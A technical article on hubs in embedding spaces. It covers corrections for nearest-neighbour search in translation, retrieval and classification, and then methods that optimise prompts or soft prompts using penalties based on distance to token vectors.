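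Nearly perpendicular vectors should produce this result. A random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.028 in absolute value with a typical token, and only about 0.12 with the closest of the 50,257 tokens. If two tokens both have a similarity of 0.12 to the same direction, that shared component adds just 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 to their similarity with each other. Being on the same list is therefore almost no evidence that two tokens are alike. The exceptions probably come from groups of tokens that are close together, because a direction near one member is likely to be near the others too.

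Researchers often interpret a direction inside a model by listing the tokens nearest to it. In GPT-2 Large, a list whose highest similarity is around 0.12 is no better than chance, even if a few of its tokens seem to share a theme.

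## Searching by nearest neighbour and correcting for hubs

In a nearest-neighbour search, hubs appear on many result lists and push better answers down. The harm is easiest to measure in translation, where each query has a known right answer. Most corrections lower each stored vector's score according to how close it is to queries in general.

### Word translation

Static word embeddings trained separately on English and Italian text tend to have similar shapes. A matrix fitted to a few thousand known translations can therefore move English vectors into the Italian space. To translate a new word, a program moves its vector and looks up the nearest Italian word.

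Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, mapped English word vectors to Italian ones with a matrix fitted by least squares to 5,000 translation pairs. With 200,000 words in each language, nearest-neighbour search translated 30.3% of 1,500 new English words correctly. They then listed the 20 nearest Italian neighbours of each test word and counted how many lists each Italian word was on. The average is 0.15. When they searched with the vectors of the correct Italian translations, no word was on more than 11 lists. With the mapped English vectors, the largest hub was on 57 lists in one version of the fit and 40 in another.

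Many of the hubs were rare junk strings, such as "blockmonthoff" and "04.02.05". In a larger set of queries, "11/09/2002" appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists of 110 English words and ranked first for "backwardness". Ordinary words could also be hubs, such as "Dio" (Italian for "god"), which ranked first for "almighty", "righteousness" and "jehovah".

Dinu and colleagues did not explain why the mapping makes hubs worse, but least squares is a likely cause. When the training pairs leave a translation uncertain, a prediction near the average of the possible translations gives the smallest error. The mapped words then crowd together, and any Italian word in that region is close to many of them. Two of their results fit this explanation. Words closer to the average test vector tended to appear on more lists, and a map trained to rank the right word above wrong ones reached 38.4% without any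 correction for hubs.

### Passages, pictures and songs

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of texts and giving the passages they find to a language model. *HypRAG* (2026) measured hubs in such a search with 6,980 questions and 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard benchmark. With one way of computing the passage vectors, 97.45% of the passages did not appear in the top ten for any question.

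Part of that figure is to be expected, because the lists have 69,800 places in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out, and most passages probably answer none of the questions. But the other 2,550 passages filled every place, so each was on 27 lists on average. *HypRAG* attributes this to a step that moves the vectors towards the centre of the space. The model uses a curved space, so the extreme figure may not apply to ordinary embeddings, although averaging the token vectors in a Euclidean space also produced severe hubness.

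Hubs first attracted attention in music recommendation, where some songs appeared on many lists and others, called orphans, appeared on none. Image search has the same problem. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) cites a system in which one image was in the top ten 1,062 times. After a correction that takes local distances into account, the most frequent image appeared 54 times.

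### Approximate neighbour graphs

An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. To save time, large databases often use an approximate index. One common kind is a graph that links each vector to its nearest neighbours, and hubs make this graph harder to build.

NN-Descent builds an approximate K-nearest-neighbour graph. It starts by giving every point a list of K random neighbours. In each round, it takes each point and gathers the points on its list and the points whose lists include it. It compares the gathered points with each other and updates their lists whenever it finds a closer neighbour. It stops when few lists change.

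In *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data* (2018), Bratić, Houle and colleagues ran NN-Descent on 10,000 normally distributed points and measured recall, the share of true neighbours that it found. In 100 dimensions, recall was 38% for K = 10, 73% for K = 20 and 98% for K = 50. With K = 50, however, the method took longer than an exact computation would have, though it might be faster on larger data sets.

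Antihubs accounted for most of the errors. Hubs quickly fill most of the lists, and an antihub that drops off the other points' lists takes part in few further comparisons, so its own list depends heavily on its random starting neighbours. Over 100 runs, the number of correct neighbours varied widely for antihubs and hardly at all for hubs. Hubs also slow the search, because a point on 500 lists generates about 125,000 pairs to compare in one round unless the program samples them.

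Bratić and colleagues propose two remedies. One replaces some of the hubs on each list with random points in every round, and the other builds the graph with a larger K and then shortens the lists. The problem should be milder for most token embeddings than for these points, because errors grew with dimension and most estimates of the tokens' intrinsic dimension are between 10 and 20.

### A worked example with three queries

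Suppose a program has to translate "cat", "dog" and "horse", and the Italian vocabulary consists of the three right answers and a hub. The cosine similarities are:

| Query | gatto | cane | cavallo | hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| dog | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| horse | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The hub is the nearest neighbour of "cat" and "horse", so two of the three translations are wrong. The error is visible only in the columns, where the hub is close to every query while each right answer is close to only one.

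Dinu and colleagues' correction reverses the search. It ranks all the queries by their closeness to each candidate, then returns for a query x the candidate in whose ranking x places highest. Ties go to the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to x. "Cat" is first in the ranking for "gatto" but second, behind "dog", in the ranking for the hub, so the method returns "gatto" for "cat". "Dog" is first in the rankings for both "cane" and the hub, and the method returns "cane" because its similarity is 0.70 against the hub's 0.66. For "horse", which is last in the hub's ranking, it returns "cavallo".

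The inverted softmax, from Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, uses the similarities themselves. An ordinary softmax would divide by a sum over candidates, which estimates how likely x is to translate to y. The inverted version divides by a sum over queries, which estimates how likely y is to translate back to x:

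score(x, y) = exp(β cos(x, y)) / Σₙ exp(β cos(xₙ, y)).

The sum runs over a sample of queries xₙ, and β controls how much more weight the closest ones get. With β = 10, "gatto" scores 403 / 457 = 0.88 for "cat". The hub has a larger numerator, 545, but its denominator is 1,683, so it scores 0.32.

Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, comes from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. It needs no β. Let r(x) be the average cosine similarity between the query and its K nearest candidates, and r(y) the average between a candidate and its K nearest queries. Then

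CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y).

With K = 2, r(cat) is 0.615, r(gatto) is 0.475 and r(hub) is 0.645. For "cat", "gatto" scores 1.20 − 0.615 − 0.475 = 0.11 and the hub scores 1.26 − 0.615 − 0.645 = 0. The results for all three queries are:

| Query | Right answer, inverted softmax | Hub, inverted softmax | Right answer, CSLS | Hub, CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
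| dog | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | −0.005 |
| horse | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.075 | −0.02 |

The term r(x) is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect which one ranks first. It matters when a program compares scores across queries, for instance to decide which translations to trust.

### Corrections for a single collection

In music recommendation or document clustering, the queries and candidates come from the same collection. The corrections for this case work on distances.

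Local scaling compares the distance between two points with the distances to their own neighbours. If σ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, the new distance is

1 − exp(−d(x, y)² / (σ(x) σ(y))).

Two points count as close only if the distance between them is small compared with each point's distances to its own nearest neighbours. A hub's neighbours are near it, so its distance to an ordinary point is large by comparison. A close variant called NICDM divides d(x, y) by √(μ(x) μ(y)), where μ is a point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours. This average varies less than the distance to a single neighbour.

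Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced, uses the distances to all points:

MP(x, y) = share of points that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is.

Suppose a hub is closer to x than 99% of the other points are, but x is closer to the hub than only 50% of them are. If the two shares are independent, the mutual proximity is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.50. A genuine neighbour with shares of 98% and 97% gets 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95, so it ranks above the hub.

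Another method removes the central position's advantage directly. It subtracts each point's squared distance to the centroid c from the squared distance between the two points:

‖x − y‖² − ‖x − c‖² − ‖y − c‖² = −2 (x − c) · (y − c).

The candidate's squared distance to the centre drops out, leaving a dot product of centred vectors. For clustered data, a local version replaces the centre c with the centroid of each point's nearest neighbours.

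### Gains in translation

Conneau and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the translation from 200,000 candidate words, using the same fitted map each time. The table gives the percentage of 1,500 English words for which the first choice was right.

| Target language | Nearest neighbour | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| French | 74.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
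| German | 68.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 40.6 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

CSLS gained 2 to 7 points, and values of K from 5 to 50 gave essentially the same results. The gain was much larger for sentences, represented by weighted averages of word vectors. The search found the right Italian sentence among 200,000 for 66.1% of English sentences, up from 42.6%. An average of many word vectors lies close to the centre of the space, which may be why hubs caused so many more errors for sentences.

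Reversing the search also raised accuracy, from 30.3% to 37.7% in Dinu and colleagues' experiments, mostly through gains on words of medium and low frequency. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the inverted softmax raised the share of correct Italian translations from 36.9% to 41.7%.

CSLS is still in use. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied it to word vectors from multilingual language models and again found that it gave more correct first choices than plain cosine similarity. CSLS does not always help, however. *ADELT* (2023), a system that translates code between deep learning libraries, matches function names by their embeddings, and its developers kept plain cosine similarity after testing CSLS.

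### Gains in classification

When the correct neighbours aren't known, researchers usually test a correction with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each item the most common label among its neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues did this on 30 data sets, where the average skewness of the 5-occurrences fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. Accuracy improved mainly where the original skewness was above about 1.4, and neither method made it significantly worse on any data set. The largest gain was on a set of tweets about musicians, where NICDM raised accuracy with five neighbours from 26.6% to 53.0%.

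The gain in accuracy is not always proportional to the drop in skewness. On Dorothea, a drug-discovery data set, mutual proximity cut skewness from 12.9 to 1.7 and NICDM cut it only to 11.7, yet both raised accuracy by about 3 points.

In the broadest comparison, *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) tested twelve methods on 50 data sets. They chose each method's settings to minimise hubness, without looking at accuracy. The scaling methods and the two that subtract squared distances to a centroid consistently reduced hubness and improved accuracy. Centring did so only under specific settings.

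### Sentence embeddings

Most of those data sets contain measurements or word counts. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* tested Sentence-BERT, a way of training language models to produce sentence embeddings. The study combined mutual proximity with a step called f-norm:

1. For each coordinate, draw as many numbers from a standard normal distribution as there are texts.
2. Give the largest number to the text with the largest value in that coordinate, the second largest to the next text, and so on.
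3. Scale every vector to length 1.

This keeps the order of the texts in each coordinate and puts the vectors on a sphere around their centre, where no text is central.

In one widely available model, the combined method cut the skewness on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, from 7.58 to 1.89, and the classification error fell from 31.8% to 28.9%. Three other pretrained models had similar gains on this data set. On news articles and Yahoo questions, where the skewness was already around 2, the error fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Across the 540 models that the researchers trained themselves, the method reduced the error in every case where the skewness was above 3.

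Mutual proximity alone left some very large hubs in place, and the skewness on 20 Newsgroups rose. Those hubs were texts that were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of the 268 such texts were on more than 100 neighbour lists, both before and after the correction. With f-norm added, every one of them was on between 4 and 17 lists. Deleting the empty texts would have been simpler, but real data may contain many kinds of junk that nobody has listed.

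The gains may not come from reducing hubness alone. F-norm gives all coordinates the same spread, so it also reduces the influence of the few dominant coordinates that distort cosine similarity in language models.

### Matching text with images

CLIP and similar models place images and their descriptions in one space, so people can search for images with a sentence. Hubs are common in these spaces too. *MINER* (2026) cites work in which a single text scored highly against many unrelated images.

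Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, extend the inverted softmax. Both methods use a table of exp(β × similarity) values, with a row for each query and a column for each image. The inverted softmax rescales every column to the same sum. Their method, Sinkhorn normalisation, then rescales every row to the same sum. This changes the column sums, so it repeats both steps until the sums settle.

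The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right image or video ranked first. The rows differ in which queries the correction could use.

| Queries used | Images, inverted softmax | Images, Sinkhorn | Videos, inverted softmax | Videos, Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain search) | 58.8 | 58.8 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| All the test queries | 66.8 | 69.3 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Training queries only | 65.1 | 66.3 | 44.8 | 44.5 |

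The corrections gained up to 10 points for images and 5 for videos when they used all the test queries. A real search engine doesn't know its future queries, and when the corrections used training queries instead, most of the gain remained for images but hardly any for videos. Pan and colleagues attribute the loss for videos to a difference between the training and test queries. Adding training images or videos as extra candidates raised the Sinkhorn figures to 67.1% and 45.2%. Queries from a different data set worked much worse.

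### What the corrections need

All the corrections for translation and image search need a sample of queries, and the results depend on how closely it resembles the real ones. Once someone has the sample, single queries are not a problem. In CSLS and the inverted softmax, the only part that affects the ranking, besides the similarity itself, is one number per candidate, which a program can compute in advance. For CSLS, it can append r(y) to each candidate's vector, double the query and append −1 to it. The dot product of the two longer vectors is then

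2 cos(x, y) − r(y),

so an ordinary dot-product index can search by the corrected score. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) describes several older corrections in this way, as different uses of a stored bank of queries.

F-norm and exact mutual proximity are harder to use for a single query. The Sentence-BERT study added all the test texts to the training texts before applying f-norm, and exact mutual proximity requires all the distances to and from each new item.

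Correcting for hubs can also take a lot of computation. For 10,000 points with 10,000 coordinates each, Feldbauer and Flexer needed 26 seconds to compute the Euclidean distances. Exact mutual proximity then took 1,382 seconds, compared with 8 for a version that assumes normally distributed distances and 3 for NICDM. All of these methods need the distance between every pair of points, so ten times as many points require at least a hundred times as much computation. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this by estimating the mean and standard deviation of each point's distances from a random sample of other points, and report that 30 are enough if the distances are roughly normal. Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues also describe approximate versions in *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data*, for which computation grows only in proportion to the number of points.

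The corrections also assume that no candidate should be returned far more often than the rest. Sinkhorn normalisation makes this explicit by giving every image the same total probability. The assumption is reasonable for a dictionary, or for a benchmark in which every image has its own descriptions, but it is wrong when one help page answers half of all customers' questions. It is also wrong for next-token prediction, where the hubs are mostly common words that belong at the top. On such data, a correction would push down good answers, and benchmarks with one right answer per query would not reveal the problem.

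### Doubts about distance as similarity

Removing hubs does not guarantee that the remaining neighbours are similar in meaning, partly because cosine similarities can depend on arbitrary choices in training, as Steck and colleagues proved. Training with cosine similarity avoids this problem, but matching the measure to the training seems to matter less than the proof suggests. In the Sentence-BERT study, the distance measure used in training did not reliably predict the error rate. Models trained with Euclidean distance produced the ten best results on news articles but did worse than the others on 20 Newsgroups.

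A second objection is that words used in similar contexts can differ in meaning. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are we describing the same sound?* that "happy" and "sad" appear in much the same sentences. They compared five embedding models with musicians' groupings of 150 words that listeners had used to describe piano performances. The cosine similarities between these words rarely fell below 0.7 in any model, but their order was still informative, since four of the five models matched the musicians' groupings significantly better than chance.

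Nastase and Merlo give good evidence for a more general claim, that a low cosine does not imply different content. Besides comparing classifiers trained on different vectors for the same sentence, they trained a small network to recognise a sentence's pattern of phrases from one kind of vector and then tested it on the others. In Electra the network still worked, although some of those vectors were almost perpendicular to the ones it had learned from. The information was therefore in the same combinations of coordinates, and cosine similarity did not detect it. The result is less informative about search, because search compares one kind of vector across different sentences and the models in the study were not trained to place similar sentences together.

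The translation results are strong evidence against the broadest of these doubts, that distance has little to do with meaning. The nearest of 200,000 Spanish words was a correct translation for 77% of English words, and correcting for hubs raised this to 81%.

Weller and colleagues proved in 2025 that a search with one vector per text needs a minimum number of dimensions to answer every query correctly. The minimum depends on which documents answer which queries. With fewer dimensions, the search must get some query wrong, however good the training is. In two dimensions, for example, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query are always next to each other on it. With 100 documents, a search can therefore return only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

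How much this matters in practice depends on the length of the lists. In principle, a dot-product search with 2k dimensions can single out any k documents from a collection of any size. Suppose each document has a different number t and is represented by the vector (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). For any k chosen documents with numbers tⱼ, the negated product of the squares (t − tⱼ)² is a polynomial of degree 2k that is zero for the chosen documents and negative for all others. The query is the list of its coefficients, without the constant term. Any ten documents can therefore be the top ten in 20 dimensions, and embedding models have hundreds or thousands.

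However, the construction requires extreme precision. With a million documents and t spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chosen documents would score higher than the next closest ones by less than one part in a billion for k = 2, a difference that 32-bit numbers cannot represent reliably. A trained model also has to place new queries correctly without knowing the answers. The practical limit is therefore tighter than the theoretical one, and it is most likely to matter for queries that require unusual combinations of documents.

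Engineers can use the vector search only to collect a few hundred candidates, which a slower model then reads together with the query and ranks. This removes many hubs from the final list, but it cannot recover a document that hubs pushed out of the candidates.

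## Penalties based on distance between word vectors

Some optimisation methods add a penalty based on distances between vectors to the quantity they minimise. One kind keeps a freely moving vector close to the vectors of real tokens, but in some models it pulls the vector towards glitch tokens instead of ordinary words. Another kind pushes vectors apart, to keep words from crowding together or to stop a model from repeating itself.

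### Optimising a vector in place of a token

Finding a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen output is hard because tokens are discrete. A program cannot shift the vector for "cat" slightly and get another token, so it cannot improve a prompt in small steps. It also cannot try every prompt, since there are about 10⁴⁷ possible GPT-2 prompts of ten tokens.

Embeddings are continuous, so a program can feed the model vectors that belong to no token, compute how the output changes with each coordinate, and move the vectors in the direction that improves the output. In prompt tuning, engineers put a few such vectors in front of the input and train them for a task while keeping the model's weights fixed. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt, and a prompt made of real tokens is called a hard prompt. *No more hard prompts* (DeSalvo, Kagy and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, in certain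 settings, the number of different texts a soft prompt can elicit grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, while for hard prompts it grows only linearly.

People who want to understand a model usually need text. Rumbelow and Watkins were looking for prompts that make a GPT model output a particular word, much as researchers generate the image that an image classifier scores highest as "goldfish". Most of the embedding space contains no tokens, and a solution found there can't be written or read as text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) adds that a model receives only vocabulary vectors in training, so its behaviour between them may be erratic.

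### The penalty and its gradient

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for distance to the nearest token. With x for the vector and eᵢ for the embedding of token i, the program minimises

task loss(x) + λ · minᵢ ‖x − eᵢ‖²,

where the task loss is small when the model produces the desired output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If e* is the token nearest to x, the gradient is

∇ task loss(x) + 2λ (x − e*).

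Each step moves x against this gradient, so the penalty pulls x straight towards e* with a strength proportional to the distance between them. Other tokens have no effect until one of them becomes the nearest, and then the pull abruptly switches to that token.

Some versions penalise the distance instead of its square, so the pull towards the token has strength λ at any distance. The pull from the squared penalty shrinks to zero as the vector approaches the token, so a task gradient of size g keeps the vector about g/(2λ) away. The unsquared penalty can hold the vector exactly on the token if g is less than λ.

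### What the penalty does in GPT-J

Measurements on GPT-J show which token is nearest to a typical vector. The following calculation uses the idealised picture behind the one-half rule, in which ordinary tokens are at distance 1 from the centroid and a glitch token is exactly on it. It also assumes that the ordinary tokens' directions are perpendicular to each other.

If the vector starts at distance 1 from the centroid in a random direction, it is about 1.41 (√2) from every ordinary token and 1.0 from the glitch token. Even the best-aligned of 50,257 tokens would be about 1.37 away, so the penalty pulls the vector towards the centroid. In the real model, 28 tokens are almost equally close to the centroid, and their distances from a random starting point differ by only about 0.001, so which of them is nearest is practically a matter of chance.

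An ordinary token y becomes the nearest only if

x · y > 1/2,

which is the one-half rule for averages applied to a single vector. A vector of length 1 must point within 60 degrees of the token, and a vector shorter than 0.5 cannot satisfy the condition at all. At the boundary, the squared penalty pulls back along y with strength λ. Once the vector has crossed, the penalty pulls forward with the same strength. To reach y, the task gradient must therefore pull towards it with a strength of more than λ as the vector nears the boundary. If λ is larger than that, the vector ends up near the middle, and rounding it returns a string such as " attRot", the token closest to GPT-J's centroid.

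Real tokens are less regular than this. Related words are closer together, and a task gradient can point consistently towards one group of them. The calculation is still a reason to start with a small λ and raise it later, and to remove known untrained tokens from the candidates.

### Starting points, lengths and scale

Rumbelow and Watkins started from the centre of a k-means cluster or from a point close to the target output, rather than from random vectors. They kept the vectors at length 1 and penalised the distance to the nearest real token. Rumbelow describes this procedure in a comment. Starting close to the target output avoids the problem, because the vector is already near an ordinary token. Starting from a cluster centre is much worse, because the two researchers kept finding glitch tokens at these centres.

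Scaling all of GPT-J's token embeddings to length 1 as well barely changes the condition for the members of a large cluster to be closer to its centre than the glitch token is. By the formula for a shared direction, their average cosine similarity, measured from the centroid, must then exceed 0.46 instead of 0.5. But a random vector of length 1 is about 1.41 from every token on this sphere, including the glitch tokens, so the pull towards them disappears.

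Rumbelow reports that the fixed length improved performance, and suspects that someone else's attempt failed to find meaningful prompts because it had no distance penalty. This guess doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting point.

The position of the glitch tokens also depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, Rumbelow and Watkins found them about as far from the centroid as possible, where they would seldom be any vector's nearest neighbour. OLMoE is more like GPT-J. Its untrained rows have almost zero length, so they are in the middle of the cloud if its centroid is near the origin, as it is in most large recent models.

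The right λ depends on how long a model's vectors are. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths for token vectors from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B. Moving a vector by 10% of the average length therefore adds about 6,000 times as much squared distance in Gemma as in Qwen. Part of the difference is because Gemma multiplies each row of its embedding table by a constant before using it, so the right λ also depends on whether the program measures distance before or after that step.

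The same measurements are evidence against fixing the length at 1 in every model. When Kielian and colleagues replaced Gemma-3-4B's token embeddings with vectors translated from other models, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning (77.48%, compared with 78.73% for the original). With vectors of the same directions but length 1, it did no better than chance.

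### Rounding at every step

A program can replace the vector with its nearest token after every step instead of penalising distance. The vector then always corresponds to real text, but it may never move. In the idealised GPT-J geometry, an ordinary token is 0.5 from the boundary with the glitch token and 0.71 from the boundary with an unrelated word. Rounding to the nearest token therefore undoes any step shorter than 0.5, except moves between close relatives such as "cat" and "Cat".

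Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by keeping two versions of the prompt. Each step of their method, PEZ, works as follows:

1. Round every vector of the continuous prompt to its nearest token.
2. Run the model on the rounded prompt and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous prompt, which keeps its position between steps.

In PEZ, small steps in the same direction add up until the vector crosses a boundary. PEZ worked with learning rates from 0.001 to 100, while two methods that round after every update did little better than random prompts at low learning rates.

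The researchers then compared accuracy on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews. They optimised every prompt on GPT-2 Large and also tried the hard prompts on OPT 6.7B, a larger model.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Large | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Rounded after every step | 87.6% | 65.3% |
| The same, with noise and a fluency penalty | 88.3% | 61.7% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 71.7% |
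| PEZ with a fluency penalty | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | cannot be transferred |

The three ways of finding hard prompts performed about equally on the model the prompts were optimised for. Restricting prompts to real tokens lowered the score by about 5 points compared with a soft prompt. PEZ's advantage was larger on the second model, but results there varied by 3 to 7 points between prompts.

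Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find text that describes a picture. They maximised the similarity between the prompt and the picture in a version of CLIP and gave the prompt to an image generator. On a set of web images, the generated pictures had a similarity to the originals of 0.697 with 8-token PEZ prompts and 0.408 with soft prompts, even though the generator uses the same text encoder. Real tokens seem to limit how far the optimiser can exploit peculiarities of one model. The prompts mix sensible words with strings such as "regrann", which was necessary for a coherent picture of a surfer.

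Rounding only to a chosen list of keywords raised the similarity further, to 0.702. On a set of AI-generated paintings, it raised the similarity from 0.711 to 0.740. The list came from existing image prompts, so this does not test glitch tokens, but it shows that restricting the vocabulary need not make the results worse.

### Weights over the vocabulary

A third approach optimises a weight for every token in the vocabulary instead of the coordinates of a vector. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings. To produce text, the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position. This calculation doesn't use distance, so a central position gives a glitch token no advantage. If the token embeddings are perpendicular, x · y is the weight of y. A word with a weight of 0.4 can therefore have by far the largest weight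 while the glitch token is still nearest to the average.

The difficulty is that the model may respond well to a mixture and badly to its largest ingredient. An entropy penalty addresses this by adding a multiple of

H = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ

to the loss. H is zero when one token has all the weight and largest when all weights are equal. Its gradient raises the score of every token whose weight is above exp(−H) and lowers the rest. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 1.03 and the threshold is 0.36, so only the first token gains. An entropy penalty thus strengthens whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it would work well alone, and applying it too early has much the same effect as choosing at random.

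Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, control the sharpness of the weights with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on one token. They add random noise to the scores to imitate drawing a token, and they learn a separate temperature for each position in the prompt.

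They tested this on two SmolLM models, with 135 million and 3 billion parameters, by searching for prompts that produce a given sequence of 20 tokens. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, their method reproduced the targets perfectly or almost perfectly, including sequences to which the model assigned low probability. A version with one fixed temperature did barely better than a simple trial-and-error method. The prompts shared fewer than 20% of their tokens with the targets, so the method was not just putting the target in the prompt for the model to repeat.

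The best results came from a starting temperature of 100. At that temperature every token has nearly the same weight, so the vector starts almost at the centroid, the worst place for a penalty on distance to the nearest token.

### Penalties on improbable text

A fluency penalty adds a small multiple of the prompt's improbability under the language model. It provides information that distance does not, because a model normally gives an untrained token a very low probability wherever the token's vector lies.

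The penalty made little difference in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on GPT-2 Large was 88.12% without it and 88.05% with it, and the gains on other models were smaller than the variation between prompts. The penalty's weight was only 0.003, which may explain why the prompts were still far from normal prose.

A prompt may not need to be readable to work. *Strings from the Library of Babel* reports that random tokens, used as a separator in text classification prompts, came within 1% of earlier methods in which a language model optimises the prompt. The random separators beat strong human-written baselines by 12% on average, over nine tasks and eight models. When a strange prompt works, that is therefore only weak evidence that the optimiser found something meaningful.

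Optimised prompts do have some structure. *Evil twins are not that evil*, a study of six language models, finds that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. A small share of the earlier tokens can be deleted, probably because the optimiser had to fill a fixed number of token positions.

### Soft prompts with misleading neighbours

One way to interpret a trained soft prompt is to list the token nearest to each of its vectors. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that this list can be almost any text. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large and added a penalty for squared distance to a text they chose, rather than to the nearest tokens. The 62 texts they used were instructions for other tasks and random sentences, including a line of program code. After training, they replaced each vector with the token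 that had the highest dot product with it, then measured the word overlap between the result and the chosen text on a scale where 100 means identical.

| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
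| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

A prompt that reads as an instruction to combine two facts can sort news stories by topic. Correct descriptions of the tasks were no better as targets than unrelated texts. The average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6% for the correct descriptions and about 1.5% for the unrelated texts. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

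Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the size of each token's region. Infinitely many vectors round to the same token, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within one region. The number of coordinates also helps, because a 14-token prompt for GPT-2 Large has 17,920 adjustable numbers, so every vector can move a little in many useful directions without leaving its region. With only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60.

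The nearest tokens may still contain a trace of the task. In some published examples, one word of the chosen text had changed to "terrible" in the film-review task and to "Category" in the news task. Other words changed to "Messi" and "GoPro", so a reader who didn't know the task would have trouble picking out the clue.

This result limits what any distance penalty can achieve. A vector close to a token rounds to that token, but the rounded prompt may behave differently from the soft one. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* states that replacing a trained soft prompt with its nearest tokens loses all the gain in performance. Khashabi and colleagues expect the same problem for weights over the vocabulary, since a set of weights also specifies a vector. PEZ and similar methods avoid the problem because they evaluate the rounded prompt.

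*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) replaces the list of neighbours with a trained translator. The translator has the same architecture as the model and learns to turn a soft prompt into a description from many constructed pairs of the two. Its descriptions are fluent and agree substantially with the correct ones.

### Learned vectors far from every token

Without a penalty, trained soft-prompt vectors often end up far from any token. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, found that the vectors' final positions depend strongly on the distribution from which training starts, and that models can work well with vectors from new regions of the embedding space. This dependence also applies to Khashabi and colleagues' prompts, which all started at the embeddings of the chosen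 text.

Kielian and colleagues trained a single linear layer to turn the output of a speech encoder into input vectors for Gemma-3-4B, a language model whose weights they kept fixed. The combination got 2.98% of words wrong on clean recordings, compared with 4.05% for the speech model's own decoder, even though the vectors were far from every token embedding.

They then tried to pass these vectors to a second language model through another linear map. A map fitted to the speech vectors worked, with an error rate of 3.22% for the best pair. Maps fitted to the two models' shared tokens, or to text, failed in all 113 configurations, and none of the 628,167 transcripts had an error rate below 50%. The relation between two models' token embeddings is evidently a poor guide to how their spaces relate away from the tokens. The experiment covers only speech, and vectors learned for other purposes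 may lie closer to the vocabulary.

Pulling such a vector towards a meaningful point can make it worse at the task it was trained for. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, trained two vectors per text so that Llama-3.2-1B would reproduce the whole text in one pass. They started one vector at a sentence embedding of the text and penalised its angle to that embedding. With a penalty weight of 0.02, reproduction remained mostly successful, but the cosine similarity between the vector and the embedding ended near zero. A weight of 0.5 kept the similarity higher but made reproduction much worse.

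A different penalty worked better. It required only that the similarities between pairs of vectors match those between the corresponding sentence embeddings, regardless of each vector's position. Reproduction remained accurate, and the similarities matched significantly better. This penalty leaves the whole set of vectors free to rotate into a region that suits the model.

### Pushing the vocabulary apart

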